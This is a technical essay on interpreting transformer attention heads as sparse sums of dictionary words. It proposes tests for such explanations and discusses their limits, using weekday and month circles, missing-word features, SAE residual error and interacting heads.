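Another test is to add words to the dictionary and rerun SOMP. An exact synonym can replace a chosen word but should leave the theme intact, whereas a more general term can change the explanation. In the earlier example with two months, adding "month" to a dictionary of "July" and "December" removes one of them from SOMP's two-word list. Both lists fit the data perfectly, so explained variance doesn't reveal the change. We can also delete each chosen word in turn and rerun the algorithm. If deleting a word lowers explained variance only from 40% to 39%, another word could have taken its place.

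Raising K only adds words to the end of an OMP list, but it can change the coefficients of the earlier words a great deal, as "pet" showed. SpLiCE's list can both gain and lose words as its penalty changes. For ranking heads, the relevant test is whether the same heads rank highest at 10, 25 and 50 atoms.

Learned dictionaries add another source of variation. Gentile and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on similar datasets can produce entirely different dictionaries, so a support that is stable for one SAE should also be checked against a second SAE trained from a different random start.

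### What a language-model judge can rate

Some judges are given only the words, so their ratings measure readability. For example, when GPT-5-mini rates how clearly five phrases share a theme, the rating would be the same if we had attached the phrases to the wrong singular vector.

COMP could produce a readable explanation that is false. If it were given a random vector in 768 dimensions, the first phrase would match only by chance, with a cosine similarity of about 0.18, and an unrelated second phrase could score no more than that. With the similarity reward at its usual setting of 0.3, a phrase with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first would score 0.24 from that reward alone. COMP would therefore tend to choose phrases similar to an arbitrary first phrase, and a judge could rate the resulting list highly.

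Other judges use a description to predict which inputs activate an atom, so a false description can lower the score. The score also depends on which inputs the judges see. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly lower scores on randomly selected text than on a mixture that included the strongest activations, although learned features still scored higher than the baselines. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, where half of the examples activated the atom, predictions from the descriptions were 88% accurate for the SAE whose atoms stayed near their random starting points and 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE.

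Even a perfect prediction shows only when an atom is active, not what the network does with it. For a SOMP list, we could give the judge the words and two new prompts, and ask which prompt produces the larger head output along those words. Repeating the test with lists from other heads would show how much the head's own list helps the judge.

### A protocol for word lists

The following four tests would take a list of words from a plausible description to a claim with evidence behind it.

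1. **Held-out reconstruction.** Choose the words on half of the inputs. On the other half, keep the words fixed, refit the coefficients and report explained variance, along with K/r and the share that the first K principal components from the first half explain.
2. **Random dictionaries of equal size.** Repeat the whole selection with rotated dictionaries and with random words. If the words are no better than chance, the real dictionary has a 5% chance of beating all of 19 rotated ones. Among 1,024 heads, about 51 would pass by luck, so a search over all heads needs many more rotations.
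3. **Resampling.** Draw 100 new samples with replacement and report how often each word and each theme appears. Then add synonyms and general terms, delete the chosen words one at a time, and vary K.
4. **An intervention with a stated prediction.** Before changing the head, write down which outputs should change, in which direction and by how much. Compare the effect with that of random heads that match in layer and in output size.

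The prediction should distinguish the description based on the chosen words from the closest alternative. For Mistral-7B's months head, the logit-lens list suggested the alternative that the head deals with time in general. If the head deals only with months, flipping it should reduce correct answers that are months without affecting answers about weekdays and mealtimes. If it deals with time in general, correct answers should fall in all three categories, so a test on months alone couldn't distinguish the two descriptions.

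These tests need little computation. Five rounds of SOMP for every head in Mistral-7B take about a minute on one graphics processor, so running it on 100 random dictionaries and on 100 resamples would take a little over three hours.

| Method | Reconstruction | Random dictionary | Stability | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | Partial: high accuracy, but at K = 60 almost any directions would do | Passes on accuracy for all heads together | Partial: good for the letters head, poor for "Scenery" | Passes for location in ViT-L, weakly in ViT-H |
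| SpLiCE | Partial: good accuracy, low similarity to the original vectors | Often fails on similarity | Resampling doesn't apply to one image | Partial: edits change the word sum, not CLIP |
| SITH with COMP | Partial: weaker fit than non-negative OMP | Untested in the published comparison of selection rules | Weights need no resampling, but the dictionary and K still matter | Passes for backgrounds, with small gains elsewhere |
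| SOMP in *Head Pursuit* | Partial: separate data for choosing and flipping country heads | None in the main text | Partial: similar heads for two digit datasets | Passes for several concepts, most clearly colours |

No method passes all four tests. Interventions provide the best evidence, but they mostly support broad labels such as "location" or "colours", not the individual words. The random-word test would be easy to add to *Head Pursuit*. Basile and colleagues could rank the heads again from the same recorded outputs, and would need new model runs only to flip the heads that the random words select.

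## What a short sum of fixed directions cannot express

A list of words could pass all four tests and still be the wrong kind of description. Every method so far describes a component's output as a sum of a few fixed directions, and the tests mostly compare one such sum with another. Some limits would therefore remain even if an algorithm could try every support and return the best one. The output may follow a curve or contain something that no word in the dictionary represents, and even a perfect description of the output would not show what the network does with it.

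### Late heads need many directions

In *ResiDual*, Basile and colleagues measured how flat the outputs of attention heads are. They ran five families of vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, on 80,000 ImageNet images and estimated the dimension of each head's outputs in two ways. The linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The nonlinear estimate, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

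TwoNN estimates the dimension d of a set of points from the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. If the points locally fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the points, which is half of them on a curve and a quarter on a surface. Because the ratios depend only on nearby points, they can be used to estimate d however much the curve or surface bends over longer distances.

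The two estimates were close in early layers. The linear estimate kept growing towards the output, while the nonlinear one peaked around the middle of the network and then fell. The pattern was similar in all five families, although they differ in training method. Basile and colleagues conclude that the outputs of late heads lie along curved surfaces, which no small set of directions can cover.

Sparse sums of fixed directions can also produce such a gap without any curvature. Suppose a head has 60 perpendicular atoms and each output is a sum of three of them. Near any one output only three coefficients vary, so the local dimension is 3, but PCA needs about 60 components because different outputs use different atoms. The measurements are therefore clearer evidence against a short list of directions shared by all of a head's outputs, as in SOMP and TextSpan, than against sparse sums in general.

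### Weekdays on a circle

A circle is the simplest curved case. One angle specifies a point on it, but reconstructing the points takes two directions because the circle spans a plane. If the points are evenly spread, a single direction can explain at most 50% of the variance.

Suppose a head writes the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and the dictionary contains the same seven vectors. All seven atoms tie in SOMP's first round. If we pick Monday, the second round is a tie between Wednesday and Saturday. If we then pick Wednesday, the two atoms explain 100% of the variance, and Friday becomes −1 Monday − 0.45 Wednesday. The list omits five of the seven days, and the coefficients make little sense to a reader. The sum also doesn't show that the outputs lie on a circle, because it allows any point in the plane, including three times Monday, which the head never writes.

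Such circles exist in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature truly multi-dimensional if it is not reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and features for different dog breeds are never active together. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are dependent because if the first is 0.5, for example, only two values are possible for the second.

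To find irreducible features, Engels et al. grouped the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity, reconstructed GPT-2's representations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They also found weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B, but found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know why.

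The models also depend on these circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a prompt about the other day.

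### Seven spokes

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may also have meanings, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in more detail and reached a different conclusion.

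Researchers fitted a ring through the representations of the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and moved representations around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they repeated this at a layer close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why earlier steering experiments had suggested a continuous ring.

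Clock times shifted a weekday's representation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

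Uncertainty about the day didn't produce representations in the gaps between days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed near the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days. It moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain, and was 21% to 27% closer when both days were equally likely.

These results favour sparse sums. If each weekday is a separate direction whose strength falls with uncertainty, one atom per day describes it well. OMP with K = 1 would then select the right day's atom for each example, and the failure in the example above comes from SOMP's requirement that all examples share two atoms. But weekdays are an easy case for sparse sums because they take only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. They also caution that researchers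 don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model normally uses.

### Features without a word

A missing word can be harder to notice than a curve. Suppose a head writes a direction for turquoise, and the dictionary has "blue" and "green" but not "turquoise". If "blue" and "green" are perpendicular, the direction might be

turquoise = 0.7 blue + 0.6 green + a remainder

where the remainder is perpendicular to every atom. OMP returns "blue" and "green", which explain 85% of the squared length. It could return the same two words for a head that adds blue and green as separate features.

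Gentile and colleagues raise a similar problem in their paper on SITH. If a singular vector represents a red apple, the nearest single phrase may be only "apple" or "red", so they argue for using a sum of several phrases. A sum can recover both words, but it doesn't show whether the network represents redness and apples as one feature or two.

Comparing several examples can help to distinguish a head that writes turquoise from one that writes blue and green as separate features. If the head writes turquoise, the coefficients of "blue" and "green" keep the ratio 7:6 and the residual always points along the same line, whereas the ratio varies if blue and green are separate features. The principal components of the residuals after SOMP are therefore worth computing. If one component explains most of what is left, the dictionary probably lacks an atom. A feature perpendicular to all the words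 in the dictionary would remain entirely in the residual and show up in the same way.

### What the residual contains

Gentile and colleagues suggest that the part of SITH's singular vectors left over after reconstruction with 50 phrases is noise, unrelated to human concepts. CLIP's accuracy barely dropped when this part was removed, but that doesn't show that it is noise.

Research on SAEs gives reason to doubt that the unexplained part is only noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict the errors of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from the original representations. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Missing features could produce this result, because if the dictionary lacks an atom for a feature, the error contains that feature whenever it is present, and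 a linear map can often recover it.

The part that the map couldn't predict, which they call nonlinear error, behaved differently:

- **Size of the dictionary.** In the middle layers they examined, larger SAEs had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same if the number of active atoms didn't change.
- **Choice of atoms.** Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of OMP, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
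- **A second SAE.** An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error.

When the researchers added either kind of error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model's next-word predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored. So some of what the dictionary fails to express affects the model's output, and neither more atoms nor a better search removed that part.

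*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B activations from clinical text alone left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear. A dictionary that suits the data seems to capture more of the linear features. "Nonlinear" here means only that a linear map failed to predict that part of the error. The cause could be curved features, dense features that need many atoms at once, or something else.

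### Two heads with the same list

Even a complete description of what a head writes doesn't explain what the head is for. A word list doesn't show when the head attends to a position or what later layers do with its output.

Suppose two heads write at the position where a language model is about to answer "What month is six months after January?" or the same question about July. Head A writes the month named in the question, and head B writes the answer.

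| Month in the question | Head A writes | Head B writes |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 January | 2 July |
| July | 1 July | 2 January |

Head B's output vectors are head A's in reverse order, each twice as long. SOMP therefore returns the same words, "January" and "July", for both heads, with the same explained variance.

Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular and no other component affects the scores of these months. When the question is about January, July scores 2 and January scores 1, so the model correctly answers "July". If we flip head A, January's score falls to −1 and July's lead grows. If we flip head B, July's score falls to −2 and the model answers "January". From the word list, we could predict that both heads affect months, but not that head B supports the correct answer while head A raises the score of a wrong one.

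We could tell these heads apart by matching their coefficients to the prompts. But we couldn't use the coefficients to distinguish two heads that wrote the same vectors for the same prompts in different layers, even though the earlier head might act mainly through the layers after it.

Components also interact. If a neuron in a later MLP layer activates only when its input exceeds 1, and two heads each add 0.6, it activates only when both contribute. An accurate list of directions for each head wouldn't reveal this, and removing either head would have the same effect on the neuron as removing both.

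### Months that a model adds as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model represents months as a circle, so the content of its representation suggests a different, incorrect explanation, that it moves six steps around the circle.

The evidence comes mainly from swapping parts of representations between prompts. In layer 18, the researchers took the part that carries the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. The reverse swap, from a question about months into an addition problem, made the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never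 made the model output a month.

The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They used repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the 12 of months or the 7 of weekdays. At the answer position, the circle of months became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

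This is consistent with the earlier experiments on circles. Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the month or weekday at the point where the prompt names it, and Feucht and colleagues found a circle there too. Moving the representation to another month changes one of the numbers the model adds, however it adds them. An intervention can therefore show that a model depends on a circle without showing that the model calculates by moving around the circle. A circle may also be of little use to a model. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

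A word list could give "months" as an accurate label for what a head passes on from the word "August", even if the later layers use only the number eight.

### Larger dictionaries and groups of atoms

A larger dictionary can supply a missing atom, such as one for turquoise. It can also approximate a curve. With 32 atoms evenly spaced on a circle, the nearest atom to any point on the circle leaves less than 1% of that point's squared length unexplained. Two perpendicular atoms would reconstruct every point exactly, but each of the 32 could have a more specific name. However, having so many near-duplicate atoms makes OMP's choices less stable.

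*From Flat to Hierarchical* points out that when an SAE uses matching pursuit, each residual depends on the atoms already chosen, so later rounds can detect features that no single linear measurement of the input would reveal. The reconstruction is still a sum of fixed directions, though, and representing a full circle still takes at least two of them.

Another remedy is to explain a representation with groups of atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how five kinds of SAE represent curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, such as colours, temperatures and years. Ideally, a concept that spans three dimensions would use the same three atoms every time. The SAEs instead spread each concept over many partly redundant atoms. Among the atoms for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while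 others carried information about the decade. Such atoms make sense only as a group, so the name of any one of them would describe the concept poorly.

The groups are hard to find because atoms that cover different parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Cosine similarity therefore failed to group the atoms for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Statistics on which atoms tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better and also revealed an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But some atoms respond to several concepts, which makes the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as a workaround rather than a solution.

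If the groups were known, SOMP could select whole groups instead of single atoms. All seven weekdays would then count as one choice, and the explanation could show where each example lies within the group. That would fix the two-day list from the circle example, but SOMP would need to be given the groups.

### When a partial description is enough

A less ambitious reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be complete if it predicts what happens when we change the model. SITH's incomplete lists were still good enough to find the background directions in the Waterbirds experiment.

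This standard is reasonable, but it applies to one kind of change at a time. A list that predicts the effect of removing a head may fail to predict the effect of strengthening it, moving its output to another layer or changing a second head as well. In the January and July example, the list correctly predicts that flipping either head will affect the scores of months, but improving the model's answers also requires knowing which head repeats the question.

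The same applies to curved features. The words "Monday" and "Wednesday" may be all we need to tell whether a head deals with weekdays. But to steer the model from Monday to Tuesday, we also need to know whether the points in between mean anything, and we can't learn that from the two words.
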